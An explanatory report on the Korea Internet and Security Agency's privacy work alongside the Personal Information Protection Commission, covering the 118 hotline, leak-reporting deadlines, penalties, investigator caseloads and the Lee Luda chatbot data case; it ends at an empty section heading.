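# The Korea Internet and Security Agency's role in personal information protection and AI privacy cases

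## What KISA and the privacy commission each do

The Korea Internet and Security Agency (KISA) is a South Korean public body that works mainly on cybersecurity. The Ministry of Science and ICT oversees it. KISA also runs the country's complaint centre for misuse of personal information, which people can reach by calling 118. It gives technical help to the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), the regulator that decides privacy cases. KISA can take a complaint, establish facts and examine a company's systems, but only the commission can rule that the company broke the data protection law and fine it.

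Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), a guide by lawyers at the Korean firm Kim & Chang, lists three authorities that delegate information security tasks to KISA: the privacy commission, the science ministry and the Korea Media and Communications Commission, which enforces the rules on online networks and location data.

The law does not explain why a cybersecurity agency should handle privacy. The reason is probably that many of the incidents that made Koreans care about data protection were attacks on computer systems, and the people who can work out how an intruder got in can also tell whose data was taken. Kang (2025), in *Data Protection Framework*, a report for the Asian think tank LIRNEasia, traces the demand for a stricter law to cases such as the 2008 hack of the shopping site Auction, which compromised the data of 18 million users, and the 2011 leak from the social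 network Cyworld, which exposed the data of 35 million.

### The Act and the reforms of 2020

Korea's general data protection law is the *Personal Information Protection Act* (2011), or the Act. It binds public institutions, companies and individuals that keep files of personal information for their work. A presidential decree, the *Enforcement Decree of the Personal Information Protection Act* (2011), fills in the detail and contains most of the provisions that name KISA. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 17.12.2021* (2021), which cleared Korea to receive personal data from the European Union, notes that both texts are legally binding.

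The commission has existed since the Act began, but for its first nine years it was largely an advisory body. Under the Decree's 2011 transitional rules, for example, the Minister of Public Administration and Security drew up the first national data protection plan, and the commission deliberated on it. Other authorities handled enforcement. A PIPC leaflet shows three whose work later moved to the commission: the interior ministry, which oversaw the public and private sectors in general; the Korea Communications Commission, which covered online business; and the Financial Services Commission, which investigated commercial companies' use of credit data. A company could fall under several of them at once. Kang describes businesses facing duplicate requirements and audits, and small startups hiring consultants to cope.

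The National Assembly passed amendments to the Act, the Network Act (the law on online services) and the Credit Information Act on 9 January 2020. Koreans call the package the three data laws. The amendment to the Act is dated 4 February 2020, and the new rules took effect on 5 August 2020.

Its main institutional effect was to turn the commission into a regulator. Under Article 7 of the Act, the commission is formally part of the prime minister's office, but the prime minister's general power to direct government agencies does not apply when the commission investigates infringements and imposes measures. The commission has nine members, two of them full-time. The president appoints all nine, but the prime minister proposes the chair and vice chair, the chair proposes two members, the president's party recommends two, and the other parties in the assembly recommend three. Members serve three-year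 terms, renewable once, and the government cannot remove them against their will except for long incapacity, disqualification or a breach of duty.

Banks, insurers and credit agencies still answer to the Financial Services Commission for the credit information they hold, so Kang slightly overstates the reform in writing that it gave the privacy commission full authority over data protection across sectors. The European Commission left this credit information out of its 2021 decision because the Financial Services Commission oversees it.

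The reform changed who directs KISA's privacy work more than it changed the work itself. Before August 2020, the interior ministry and the Korea Communications Commission had jurisdiction over the privacy matters KISA handled; the privacy commission then took over. The complaint centre stayed at KISA. Article 59 of the Decree, which names KISA, was amended in 2013, 2014, 2017 and 2020. The first three amendments coincided with reorganisations of the ministries, but KISA remained the agency given the work throughout. The science ministry continued to oversee KISA as a whole, while the privacy commission directs its privacy work.

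### Pseudonymised information

The reforms also added to the Act the category of pseudonymised information, which is personal information altered so that it cannot identify a person without additional information. An organisation produces it by deleting part of the data, or by replacing some or all of it. Kang gives the example of a record about a doctor. The name, date of birth and occupation are deleted, the mobile number is replaced with an encrypted string, and the address is reduced to a district of Seoul, while the family members, blood pressure and yearly card spending remain. The record is still personal information covered by the Act, because somebody who could turn the string back into a phone number could identify the doctor. Anonymised information, which cannot identify anyone even when combined with other data, falls outside the Act.

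The PIPC's leaflet defines pseudonymised information more loosely, as "artificial information" such as a fictitious name, age and address. Inventing details is one way to pseudonymise information, but the legal test is whether someone could identify the person with the additional information and could not without it.

Organisations may process pseudonymised information without asking for consent if they use it for statistics, scientific research or keeping records in the public interest. The Act defines research to include technological development and privately funded research, so a company's laboratory can qualify as well as a university's. Authorised institutions may also merge pseudonymised records from different organisations, such as a telephone company and an insurer.

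### The legal basis of KISA's privacy work

KISA's authority in privacy matters comes from a few linked provisions. Prighter's *Reporting on Infringements* reproduces Article 62 of the Act in English, and the other provisions are in the Decree.

| Provision | What it provides |
| --- | --- |
| Act, Article 62(1) | Anyone who suffers an infringement of personal information rights may report it to the commission |
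| Act, Article 62(2) | The commission may designate a specialised institution to take these reports, and that institution must run a complaint centre |
| Act, Article 62(3) | The centre takes complaints, gives advice, investigates and confirms incidents, and hears the parties |
| Decree, Article 59 | The commission designates KISA as the specialised institution |
| Decree, Article 60(2) | The commission may ask the head of KISA for assistance, including technical advice, when it demands materials or carries out inspections |
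| Decree, Article 62(3) and (4) | The commission may entrust a list of further tasks to KISA or to another body with privacy expertise |

The Decree provisions cited here are from the March 2024 version. Parliament and the government have since amended both texts, effective September 2026. Law firms and the press have reported changes to penalties, leak notices and company management, but none to KISA's position.

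Article 59 names only KISA for the complaint centre. Since July 2022, the commission has been able to give the other tasks to any institution it publicly recognises as expert, and it must announce which one it has chosen. These tasks include research on privacy law and practice, public education, training specialists, international cooperation and support for new privacy technology.

The most important item on the list is Article 62(3)8 of the Decree. It allows the commission to entrust KISA with inspections and requests for materials where they relate to complaints at the centre or to technical assistance with leak reports, the notices that organisations must give the authorities after a leak. These investigative powers belong to the commission, and KISA uses them by delegation. The commission may also post its own officials to KISA to help confirm the facts of an incident.

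### KISA's technical support

Guidelines are the most visible part of the support. In March 2020, five months before the new rules took effect, KISA was already drafting guidelines on processing personal information under them, Lee reported in *KISA Establishes Personal Data Processing Guidelines for the Three Data Laws*. It was reviewing the 42 guidelines then in use, aiming to merge some of them and adapt them to sectors such as healthcare, finance, employment and education. It also planned to advise small Korean companies on the European Union's data protection law.

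KISA's role in pseudonymised information is harder to separate from the commission's. PIPC lists support for combining and using such information among its own tasks and does not mention KISA there. KISA's closest related work dates from the same weeks in 2020, when, according to Lee, it planned a legal commentary that would use worked cases to explain the amended Act's new concepts. Pseudonymised information was the most important of these.

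KISA also detects and deletes personal information exposed online, along with illegal postings, to prevent further harm to the people concerned, according to its *Personal Data Secure Usage*. This work extends abroad through the Korea–China Internet Cooperation Center, which searches Chinese-language websites for posts that expose or sell Koreans' data and asks site operators to delete or block them.

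The last kind of support is analysis during investigations, under Article 60(2) of the Decree. According to Chambers, the commission and the science ministry typically both investigate a large leak, often at the same time, and KISA assists them. The ministry focuses on the cybersecurity incident and the commission on the personal information, but much of the evidence is the same.

### What only the commission can do

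Article 62(3) of the Act gives KISA the power to "investigate and confirm incidents" but does not make it a junior regulator. KISA can establish, for example, that a file was open to the internet for a month, but the commission decides whether that was a violation. The Kim & Chang lawyers write in Chambers that KISA often investigates on behalf of the commission and the other authorities but has no law enforcement authority of its own. PIPC's *Reporting on Infringement of Personal Information* sets out a complaint route in which the authorities deal with a case and then notify KISA of the result.

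The commission can demand documents, inspect premises, order a company to correct a violation, recommend disciplinary action against those responsible, refer a case for prosecution and publish its findings. In November 2025 it referred the foreign operator of an online wiki to law enforcement after the operator refused to hand over materials on the grounds that its headquarters were overseas.

The commission also has two financial sanctions. Administrative fines are for minor violations and have a fixed maximum. Administrative penalties are for serious violations, and their maximum depends on the company's revenue. In May 2024, the commission imposed a penalty of about 15.1 billion won over a leak of chatroom users' information, about 2,000 times the 7.8 million won fine it imposed in the same case.

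The ceiling on penalties has risen twice in three years. Until 2023 it was 3% of the revenue connected with the violation. An amendment that year raised it to 3% of total revenue, minus any revenue the company can show is unrelated to the violation. This moved the burden of proof to the company, and Chambers links the change to the larger penalties that followed. The largest penalty so far is about 134.7 billion won, which the commission imposed on a telecommunications carrier in August 2025 after a leak affecting more than 23 million users.

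The second rise came with an amendment that the National Assembly adopted on 12 February 2026. The government promulgated it on 10 March and it entered into force on 11 September, as Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Act (Act No. 21445) entered into force* (2026) records. Article 64-2(2) now allows penalties of up to 10% of total revenue, again without unrelated revenue, or up to 5 billion won where a company has no revenue or nobody can readily calculate it. Chambers' *PIPA Amendment Passes National Assembly Plenary Session* (2026) sets out the cases in which the higher ceiling applies:

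- a company commits another violation that warrants a penalty, intentionally or through gross negligence, within three years of an earlier penalty;
- a violation that warrants a penalty, again with intent or gross negligence, affects 10 million people or more;
- a leak happens because the company failed to comply with a corrective order.

In all other cases, the ceiling is still 3%. For a company with 1 trillion won of relevant revenue, that means a maximum of 30 billion won instead of 100 billion. The third case requires no proof of intent or gross negligence, so failing to carry out one of the commission's orders is risky for a company.

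Below the ceiling, the commission starts from a base amount that reflects the violation and the harm, then adjusts it. Financial News' *Severe Fine of 10% of Total Revenue for Leaks* (2026) reports new increases of 20% for one repeat violation, 40% for two and 80% for three or more. A company that misses the deadline for reporting a leak or notifying the people affected, and also fails to contain the damage, can face a further increase of up to 30%. A company that invested in data protection beforehand can receive a reduction of up to 40%, although Chambers notes that intent or gross negligence rules out the mandatory reduction.

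The higher ceiling on fines does not apply retroactively. Asia Economy's *Up to 10% of Sales as Fines for Major Data Breaches* noted in May 2026 that it did not cover the cases of the retailer Coupang and the telecommunications company KT, both then under investigation. Companies can challenge the commission's penalties in court, and they do so more often as the sums grow. Chambers counts three lawsuits challenging 61.1 billion won in penalties in 2024, and seven challenging 167.4 billion won in the first eleven months of 2025.

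## How a privacy complaint or leak report is handled

Many privacy cases begin when someone complains that an organisation has misused their data, or when an organisation reports that it has leaked data. KISA can receive both. Complaints go through its complaint centre, while leak reports can lead straight to an investigation by the commission. A company that has been hacked often has to report the intrusion separately.

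### From complaint to result

A person can complain by calling 118, using the complaint centre's website or sending an email. For leaks at banks, insurers and credit agencies, they call the Financial Services Commission on 1332.

According to PIPC's published procedure, staff sort submissions into complaints, general consultations and legal inquiries, and only complaints go further than advice or an answer. Someone who only wants to know how to get their details removed from a website would probably receive a general consultation, which ends once staff give the advice. For a legal inquiry, staff prepare an opinion, send an answer and close the case.

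The complaint centre checks the facts of a complaint and writes a report, which the responsible office then reviews. At the commission, the General Investigation Division handles these cases. The case ends if the reviewers find no violation. Otherwise, the office with jurisdiction can make a recommendation, take administrative action such as a fine, or report the matter to the police or prosecutors. It tells KISA the result, and the complainant is notified.

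Someone who wants compensation should ask for dispute mediation, which is handled by the Dispute Mediation Committee. An ordinary complaint is better for someone who wants the authorities to punish a violation, but the complainant receives no money from a fine.

People can also sue. Since a 2023 amendment, courts have been able to award up to five times the proven damage if a company caused a leak intentionally or through gross negligence, according to the legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

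### The 118 hotline

KISA created the current hotline on 18 January 2010 by merging two numbers. Until then, people called 118 about hacking and viruses and 1336 about misuse of personal information. The combined line is open 24 hours a day, all year.

The 118 Counseling Center handled 4,570,777 consultations in its first ten years, or about 1,250 a day, according to Buaeri, in *KISA 118 Counseling Center 10th Anniversary... Total of 4.57 Million Consultations*. Personal information was the most common subject, at 29%, followed by spam at 20% and hacking and viruses at 17%. Many of the calls about personal information need only advice.

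The Asia Business Daily's *KISA Revamps '118 Counseling' Service for Hacking and Personal Information Breach Consultations* reports that KISA added live chat and a chatbot in January 2026. KISA hopes they will help people who find telephone calls difficult, including foreigners and people with hearing impairments. Both are on a new page at 118.kr, which also has the forms for reporting privacy violations, spam and security incidents, and links to a service that lets people check whether their own information has leaked.

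KISA used the hotline's records to create synthetic data, meaning artificial records modelled on real ones, and released this data in 2025. In April 2026, it agreed to let the foundation that runs Seoul's 120 call centre use the data to improve its AI counselling assistant, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KISA to Support Advancement of 120 Dasan Call AI Counseling Assistant*.

### The complaint centre's caseload

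The complaint centre received 40,797 cases in 2024, 50,963 in 2025 (an increase of 25%), and 12,283 in the first quarter of 2026. At the first-quarter rate, 2026 would bring about 49,100 cases, slightly fewer than 2025, although 방 (2026), in *개보위, 나주 KISA 방문 현장간담회 개최*, describes the figures as a continuing rise. One quarter is too short to establish a trend in either direction.

Lim's *210,000 Personal Information Infringement Reports and Consultations Last Year* gives a much larger figure for 2021: 210,767, twice the number in 2017. That count includes consultations and is probably broader than the recent one, so the difference does not show that complaints have fallen.

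According to Lim's figures, 44% of the reports and consultations KISA received from January 2017 to May 2022 concerned the theft or misuse of identity details such as resident registration numbers, and another 25% concerned telephone scams and other financial fraud. In many of these cases, the culprit was probably an unidentified criminal whom the commission could do little about.

There appears to be no published count of complaints about AI or deepfakes. 방 mentions deepfakes as a reason for growing public concern but gives no number.

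There seems to be no figure for how many complaints end in a penalty, but the share is probably small. The commission decided 421 cases of all kinds in 2025, fewer than one for every hundred complaints the centre received that year, although one decision can settle many complaints about the same company.

More is known about the outcome of leaks at public bodies. *공공기관 개인정보 유출 10건 중 6건은 '업무 실수'…징계권고 6%뿐* (김, 2026) reports 144 decisions between 2022 and August 2026. The commission imposed a penalty in 33 of them and a fine in 97, and recommended disciplinary action in nine. The penalties totaled about 5.4 billion won. Critics doubt that they deter much, because a public body pays them out of its budget.

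### What a hacked company must report

A company that has been hacked can face three separate deadlines, each of which starts when it becomes aware of the problem.

| Duty | Deadline | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|
| Report an intrusion into an online service | 24 hours | The science ministry or KISA |
| Report a leak of personal information | 72 hours | The commission or KISA |
| Notify the people affected | 72 hours | The people whose information leaked |

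The 24-hour rule comes from the Network Act and applies to online service providers. KISA then looks for the cause and the attacker's route. A joint team of officials and private experts, led by the science ministry, handles the largest incidents.

The 72-hour rule for leak reports comes from the Act and its Decree. Prighter's *Reporting on Divulgence of Personal Information* gives the three situations in which it applies:

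- the leak affects at least 1,000 people;
- it includes sensitive information or identifiers such as resident registration numbers;
- someone outside the organisation gained illegal access to the systems or devices used to process the information.

An organisation must report a leak caused by hacking even if it affects only a few people. If it does not yet know what leaked or when, it must report what it has confirmed and add the rest later. It can report late if a natural disaster or another unavoidable reason prevents it from reporting on time. It does not have to report the leak if it has found how the information got out and has greatly reduced the risk to the people concerned, for example by recovering or deleting the data.

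The organisation must also tell the people affected within 72 hours. It may wait if it must first take urgent steps to stop the leak from spreading, such as blocking the attacker's access, according to Prighter's *Notification of Divulgence of Personal Information*.

The amendments in force since September 2026 extend this duty to possible leaks. Ko and colleagues add that the notice must now explain how to claim damages and use dispute resolution. MLex (2026) reports that the commission's draft decree, published for comment in June, would start the 72 hours when a company learns of unauthorised access to its systems or of illegal trade in its data. People could then change their passwords before investigators had confirmed a leak, but some would receive warnings about leaks that never happened.

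In September 2026, the operator of Gangnam Unni, a platform for cosmetic medical treatment, reported a leak about 50 minutes before the 72-hour deadline. It told the commission that it had discovered unauthorised access to customers' consultation records at about 7:29 pm on 4 September, and the commission received its report at 6:38 pm on 7 September. The leak affected 219,665 people in Korea and abroad.

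The commission opened an investigation the next day, demanded documents and began on-site inspections. It is still examining whether the company met its security and notification duties. NewsTomato obtained these details from a lawmaker's office, and its article *(단독)개보위, 유출 신고 몰리는데 조사관은 정원 미달…강남언니 조사도 1년 걸릴까* (2026) does not mention any role for KISA. According to the article, a decision is expected between August and November 2027, based on how long cases usually take.

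### Reports and staff

Leak reports have grown much faster than the number of people who investigate them. The commission had about 31 investigator posts from 2022 to 2025, while the number of leak reports per post rose from 5 in 2022 to 14 in 2025. Some of those posts were unfilled, so the actual load per investigator was heavier.

| Period | Leak reports | Investigator posts | Investigators in post | Reports per investigator in post |
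|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 167 | about 31 | no figure | no figure |
| 2023 | 318 | 31 | 25 | 13 |
| 2024 | 307 | 31 | 28 | 11 |
| 2025 | 447 | 31 | 27 | 17 |
| January–October 2026 | 1,019 | 37 | 31 (August) | 33 |

The commission obtained six more posts for 2026, but in August six of its 37 posts were vacant. Meanwhile, reports rose from 72 a month in the first half of the year (432 in total) to about 147 a month in the next four months (587 in total).

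The commission objects to such calculations. It says it cannot work out an average caseload per person because its investigators also handle complaints and investigations that the commission plans itself, and some cases are far harder than others. The ratios suggest growing pressure, but they are not a good measure of individual workloads.

The commission expects leaks to get worse because AI has reduced the time and money needed for hacking, according to *올해 개인정보 유출신고, 작년 건수 2배 넘어* (유, 2026). No breakdown shows how many of the 1,019 reports involved AI. Many leaks have simpler causes. In the public sector, the most common is staff error or misconduct, such as sending a document to the wrong recipient or posting personal details on an open noticeboard. Private organisations more often leave weaknesses in systems connected to the internet.

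The average time from the start of a leak investigation to a decision was 427 days in 2023, 345 in 2025 and 369 in the first half of 2026. These averages cover only finished cases, so they don't yet show much of the effect of this year's reports. Some cases take far longer, such as one involving the retailer GS Retail, which the commission took 594 days to decide. The commission decided 126 cases of all kinds in the first half of 2026, well under half the 421 it decided in all of 2025.

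KISA's technical staff are under similar pressure. Intrusion reports rose from 1,142 in 2022 to 2,383 in 2025, while the staff who analyse them and help companies prevent another attack increased from 25 to 37. The number of reports per analyst therefore rose from about 46 to 64. KISA assigns the same investigators to more than one large incident when several happen at once, according to 서울신문's *사이버 해킹 동시다발 터지는데…“KISA 조사 인력, 대형 사고에 중복 투입”* (2026).

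These figures don't include the KISA staff who answer complaints, and the number of staff at the complaint centre does not seem to be public. The commission's chair, Song Kyung-hee, visited the centre in July 2026 to hear about its staff's difficulties and promised to ease them.

### Complaints about the wait

Companies complain that they must report within hours but then wait months for a response. *"두 달 전 신고했는데 조사 시작도 안해"⋯AI 해킹 대응 '병목' 심각* (최, 2026) describes an unnamed company that was hacked in September 2026. The company reported promptly to both KISA and the commission, partly because it had heard that even an hour's delay could look like concealment. By early December, neither had contacted it.

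While a company waits, it needs to isolate and restore its systems to protect customers, but wiping a server or changing its settings can destroy the evidence of how the attacker got in. Some companies now pay private security firms to find the cause.

The handling of a suspected hack at the telecommunications company LG Uplus shows the risk of delay. KISA warned the company of signs of an intrusion on 19 July 2025 but did not ask for the results of an internal investigation until 11 August, 23 days later. The next day, LG Uplus reinstalled the operating system on the suspect server. A partner company also reinstalled or discarded related servers. KISA began its on-site investigation on 25 August, 37 days after the warning.

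NewsTomato's *LGU+ 해킹 대응 지연에…KISA 보안 관리 체계 '질타'* (2026) reports that lawmakers criticised KISA for this at a parliamentary audit in October 2026, and for failing to identify the right server at the start. The case concerned KISA's cybersecurity work, but a wiped server can hamper a privacy investigation too.

KISA explains the wait by saying that finding a cause and helping a company prevent another attack takes one to four months on average, depending on the incident. Its staff have to examine the company's systems remotely or on site, trace the attacker's route, and then help remove malicious software and change security settings. The commission blames the sudden increase in cases and a shortage of staff, and has asked for more investigators.

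At another audit that month, Song conceded that data protection in Korea had fallen behind, according to NewsTomato's *송경희 개보위원장 "개인정보 보호 뒤처진 것 사실…체계 바꿔나갈 것"* (2026). Opposition lawmaker Cho Jung-hun complained that the commission's budget had grown by 45% without results.

### Sorting cases by gravity

The commission's main remedy is to handle cases differently depending on their gravity. In July 2026 it told the president that it planned a dedicated taskforce for leaks of a million records and a faster procedure for smaller cases, according to MLex's *South Korea to create dedicated taskforce to expedite privacy probes* (2026). It has sorted cases by gravity since September, according to 최, and it announced the full plan on 2 October.

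A case counts as important if it affects at least a million people, causes serious public concern or involves the hacking of a major public system. The commission aims to finish important cases within 12 months, ordinary ones within six and minor ones within three. *개인정보위, 대형 유출 '중요사건'으로 묶는다⋯12·6·3개월 처리체계 도입* (최, 2026) reports that the commission had about 15 important cases at the end of September. In important cases, it will send a response team as soon as an incident happens, to preserve evidence and check that the organisation is warning the people affected.

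The plan also partly addresses the companies' complaint about not being kept informed. The commission now has 14 days from designating a case to decide whether to investigate. It will tell the organisation if it decides not to, and will give notice when an investigation overruns.

*정부, 개인정보 유출·침해사고 더 빠르게 처리...투명성도 높여* (방, 2026) reports that the commission plans to save time on smaller cases by deciding similar ordinary cases together. A subcommittee will also take over cases with expected penalties of up to 100 million won, which made up 107 of the 200 penalty cases the commission analysed. The commission hopes to raise this limit later to 1 billion won, which would cover 85% of the cases analysed. KISA will share material from its report management system with the commission's investigators.

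In minor cases, the commission plans to waive the first fine for small businesses and offer technical help instead. This could disappoint a complainant who wanted the business punished, but it may do more to prevent another leak.

The targets will be hard to meet with the present staff. Kang Dae-hyun, who heads the commission's investigation division, has acknowledged that some ordinary cases due for a decision in late 2026 may miss the six-month limit. The targets apply to the commission's cases, not to KISA's technical analysis. Hwang Seok-jin, a professor of information security at Dongguk University, points out that companies have fixed deadlines for reporting, while the government has no clear deadline for its initial response.

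## The Lee Luda chatbot and the use of personal data to train AI

Lee Luda was a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student, launched on Facebook Messenger by the Seoul startup Scatter Lab on 23 December 2020. The company had built it from private conversations that people had submitted to two of its other apps. In April 2021, the commission penalised Scatter Lab, the first time a Korean authority had sanctioned an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal information. KISA took part in the investigation, but little is known about what it did.

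### How the chatbot used people's messages

The two apps, Science of Love and Text At, analysed the emotions in conversations on KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging service. Between February 2020 and January 2021, Scatter Lab used the conversations it had collected through the apps in two ways for Lee Luda.

Scatter Lab trained the chatbot's model on about 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 users. The Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, reports in *South Korea* that the company made no effort to delete or encrypt the names, mobile numbers and addresses in those messages.

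It also put about 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a reply database. Lee Luda chose its replies from these messages, so a user could receive one that a real woman had sent to someone she knew.

The chatbot attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks. Users complained that it made racist and homophobic remarks and insulted disabled people, and suspicions grew that Scatter Lab had obtained its training data unlawfully. The company suspended the service in January 2021. The commission's case concerned only personal information, because the Act does not regulate offensive language.

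### KISA's part in the investigation

A commission spokesman announced the investigation on 13 January 2021, according to Lee (2021) in *South Korean AI developer shuts down chatbot following privacy violation probe*. The Future of Privacy Forum says the investigation began on 12 January. On 13 January, officials from the commission and KISA visited Scatter Lab's Seoul office together, Cho reported in *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy*.

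Two days later, Scatter Lab promised to discard the chatbot's database and model once the investigation was over. Koo names KISA and the commission as the investigators in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*.

The published accounts of the decision do not describe KISA's work after the visit, and they attribute all the findings to the commission. KISA's staff probably helped to examine the company's systems and data, because the Decree provides for this kind of technical assistance. The accounts do not show which findings, if any, depended on their work.

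### What the commission found

The commission decided the case on 28 April 2021, about 100 days after the investigation began. It found eight violations of the Act, which Jo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, describes. Five concerned the two apps:

- Scatter Lab did not inform users clearly and obtain their clear consent;
- it collected information from children under 14 without their guardians' consent;
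- it processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent;
- it kept the information of people who had closed their accounts;
- it did not destroy or separately store the information of people who had been inactive for over a year.

The other three concerned Lee Luda:

- Scatter Lab again collected information from children under 14 without their guardians' consent;
- it used the KakaoTalk messages for a purpose other than the one for which it had collected them;
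- it published messages containing identifying details on GitHub, a site where developers share code.

The company had set no age limit for any of the services. It collected information from 48,000 children through Text At, 120,000 through Science of Love and 39,000 through Lee Luda, according to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021). These figures total 207,000, although some children may have used more than one service.

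Jo's list contains no separate violation concerning the users' conversation partners. Science of Love users could submit a partner's messages along with their own, and in January Cho had identified the partners' consent as one of the main issues.

### Why "new service development" was not valid consent

Scatter Lab had included "new service development" in the apps' privacy policies and treated logging in as agreement, so it considered users to have consented to the use of their data for Lee Luda.

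The commission disagreed, reasoning that logging in to have a conversation analysed did not mean agreeing to every later use of it, and that the words "new service development" were too vague for users to foresee a chatbot. Park (2021), in the law journal note *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA*, explains that the commission also considered that this particular service could reveal users' conversations to other people. Users might suffer harm they could not have predicted when they logged in.

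Four civic groups, including Lawyers for a Democratic Society and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, had already criticised the login method. According to Choi, in *Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy Urge Thorough Investigation*, they argued that the Act requires a company to get separate consent for each item.

According to Park, a company collecting conversations often does not know what it will build with them, and asking everyone for consent again later is difficult, so it describes the purpose in broad terms. But a broader description makes it harder for users to foresee how their data will be used, which makes their consent less likely to be valid.

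### Why the GitHub posting broke the law

From October 2019 to January 2021, Scatter Lab kept AI models and 1,431 KakaoTalk messages on GitHub. The messages contained 22 first names and 34 place names, and showed people's gender and whether they were friends or lovers.

Article 28-2(2) of the Act prohibits anyone who gives pseudonymised information to a third party from including details that could identify a person. A first name alone may not identify anyone, but an acquaintance could recognise someone from their first name, neighbourhood and relationship. Because anyone could open the GitHub page, Scatter Lab had no control over who might recognise the people in the data. Scatter Lab first posted the data before the rules on pseudonymised information took effect in August 2020, but it stayed online for about five months afterwards.

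The company admitted the mistake in January 2021. It said that the material was a test sample of 100 conversations, containing about 1,700 sentences, and that its automatic filter had missed some names.

Park considers this a general difficulty with conversations. A database has a column for names, which a company can delete, but in a chat personal details can appear anywhere, and finding all of them is almost impossible. He suggests that the authorities should not punish a company for missing some unless it did so intentionally or through gross negligence. This would help a company that had filtered its data carefully and overlooked a few details, but not one that had trained a model on unfiltered messages.

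### The penalty and the reactions to it

The commission imposed a penalty of 55.5 million won (a "surcharge" in some English accounts) and fines of 47.8 million won. The total of 103.3 million won was worth about $92,900 at the time, or 172 won (15 US cents) for each of the 600,000 users. The commission also ordered the company to correct the violations.

The penalty was probably low partly because penalties were then capped at 3% of the revenue connected with the violation, which could not be much for a startup's new chatbot. Losing the chatbot's database and model may have cost the company more than the penalty.

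In its first apology, on 13 January, Scatter Lab maintained that there was "no legal issue" with the consent it had obtained, and offered to delete data only for users who asked. Users demanded that it destroy all the KakaoTalk data. On 15 January it agreed to discard the chatbot's database and model, but still intended to keep the original conversations unless users objected. It also insisted that it had de-identified the data and that there was no risk of a leak. The commission later found that the company had not removed any personal details from the training data.

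After the decision, the company said it felt "a heavy sense of social responsibility" and would carry out the corrective measures. It also promised to restrict its services for children under 14.

The civic groups called the case a disaster. They asked for clear legal rules on AI as well as a penalty for the company, arguing that society could not rely on companies' goodwill.

Yoon Jong-in, then the commission's chair, said the debate over the case was unusually intense and admitted that "even the experts did not agree". The commission had consulted companies, lawyers, academics and civic groups. Yoon did not explain the disagreement in his published remarks, but one likely issue is whether developing a commercial chatbot counts as scientific research, for which the Act allows the use of pseudonymised information without consent. Park reads this exception as covering the development of new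 services.

### The users' lawsuit

Some users also sued Scatter Lab. On 12 June 2025, more than four years after the commission's decision, the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled in their favour. The court found that the company had not obtained clear and meaningful consent, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. It also rejected the company's defences that it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and that training the chatbot was scientific research.

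The court awarded each affected user in the case between 100,000 and 400,000 won. Even the lowest award was about 580 times the commission's penalty per user. If all 600,000 users had received the lowest award, the company would have owed 60 billion won. A lawsuit can therefore cost a company much more than the commission's penalty, but only if enough people join it and are willing to wait.

In July 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Lee, 2025) reported that Scatter Lab had appealed. There appears to be no published ruling on the appeal, so the awards are not final.

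### The self-checklist for AI developers

On 31 May 2021, a month after its decision, the Personal Information Protection Commission published the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Personal Information Protection Self-Checklist* for companies that build or run AI services. The checklist contains 16 items and 54 more detailed checks, covering the stages from planning a service to destroying its data. Some restate legal duties, and others are recommendations. According to Koo's *Preventing a Second Lee Ruda Incident*, the commission planned to brief AI startups and use the checklist when advising smaller companies.

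KISA's role in the checklist is clearer than its role in the investigation. The Korean edition names the commission as publisher and KISA as the supporting agency, but does not specify which parts KISA worked on. It directs questions about the checklist and the law to KISA's complaint centre and the 118 hotline. It also suggests that developers ask KISA, which may later help to investigate their service, for help with analysing risks, checking safety and interpreting the law before they build it.

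The checklist includes an example of how to ask for consent to use conversations as training data. The company should:

- name the data, such as conversations from a particular social network;
- give a specific purpose, such as training the chatbot algorithm of a named service;
- state how many months it will keep the data;
- tell people that they may refuse, and what happens if they do.

In the checklist's example of invalid consent, a company puts broad purposes in its privacy policy, provides a link and treats users as having agreed, even though they have not read it. This closely resembles Scatter Lab's method.

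A company usually does not need new consent to train AI on information collected for a service if the AI improves that same service, because users can expect this use and it is unlikely to harm them unfairly. On this reasoning, Scatter Lab might have been able to use the conversations to improve Science of Love's analysis, but Lee Luda was a different service with a different audience.

The commission also distinguishes between developing AI and operating it. Building, training and testing a model can count as scientific research, for which a company may be able to use pseudonymised information without consent, but running a service generally does not. If Scatter Lab had properly pseudonymised the 9.4 billion training messages, it would have had a stronger argument for using them. The reply database would still have been a problem, because the chatbot showed its contents directly to users.

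The commission expects companies to pseudonymise the content of conversations as well as the speakers' identities. It advises them to publish only anonymised information, because they cannot know what other information whoever sees it might have.

The commission has since issued guidance on using public data for training and, in February 2025, a model for managing AI privacy risks. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists both. On 6 August 2025, the commission issued guidelines on generative AI, which Baker McKenzie's *South Korea Sets AI Standard* discusses.

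### When an outside AI provider reuses customer data

Scatter Lab collected the messages and trained the model itself. Many companies now send their customers' information to an AI service run by someone else, which makes it harder to tell who is responsible for any training. In December 2026, KISA published an analysis of this problem by Cho Soo-young, a law professor at Sookmyung Women's University, in the seventh volume of its reports on personal information issues.

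According to 최's summary of the argument, an AI provider that summarises customer calls or drafts replies for a company is doing the company's work, and the Act treats this as outsourcing. On this argument, if the provider keeps the information and uses it to improve its own model, it is pursuing its own purpose, and the company may have given the information to a third party. To do that, the company must tell customers who will receive the information and why, and obtain their consent, unless it has another legal basis. A company that does neither may be breaking the law and may have to pay damages.

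Settings that let users opt out of training give no control to people whose personal data someone else enters. OpenAI, for example, can use conversations and files from personal ChatGPT accounts to improve its models unless the account holder turns this off. If an employee pastes a job application into such an account, the applicant cannot change the setting and may not know that the account exists.

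Cho recommends that companies' contracts prohibit AI providers from using customer information for training or service improvement, and specify who is liable if something goes wrong. These recommendations come from a scholar's analysis that KISA published, so they do not bind companies as a commission decision would. But they apply the same principle as the Lee Luda decision, that people who provide information to get one service have not agreed to its use in another.

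### The new exception for AI development

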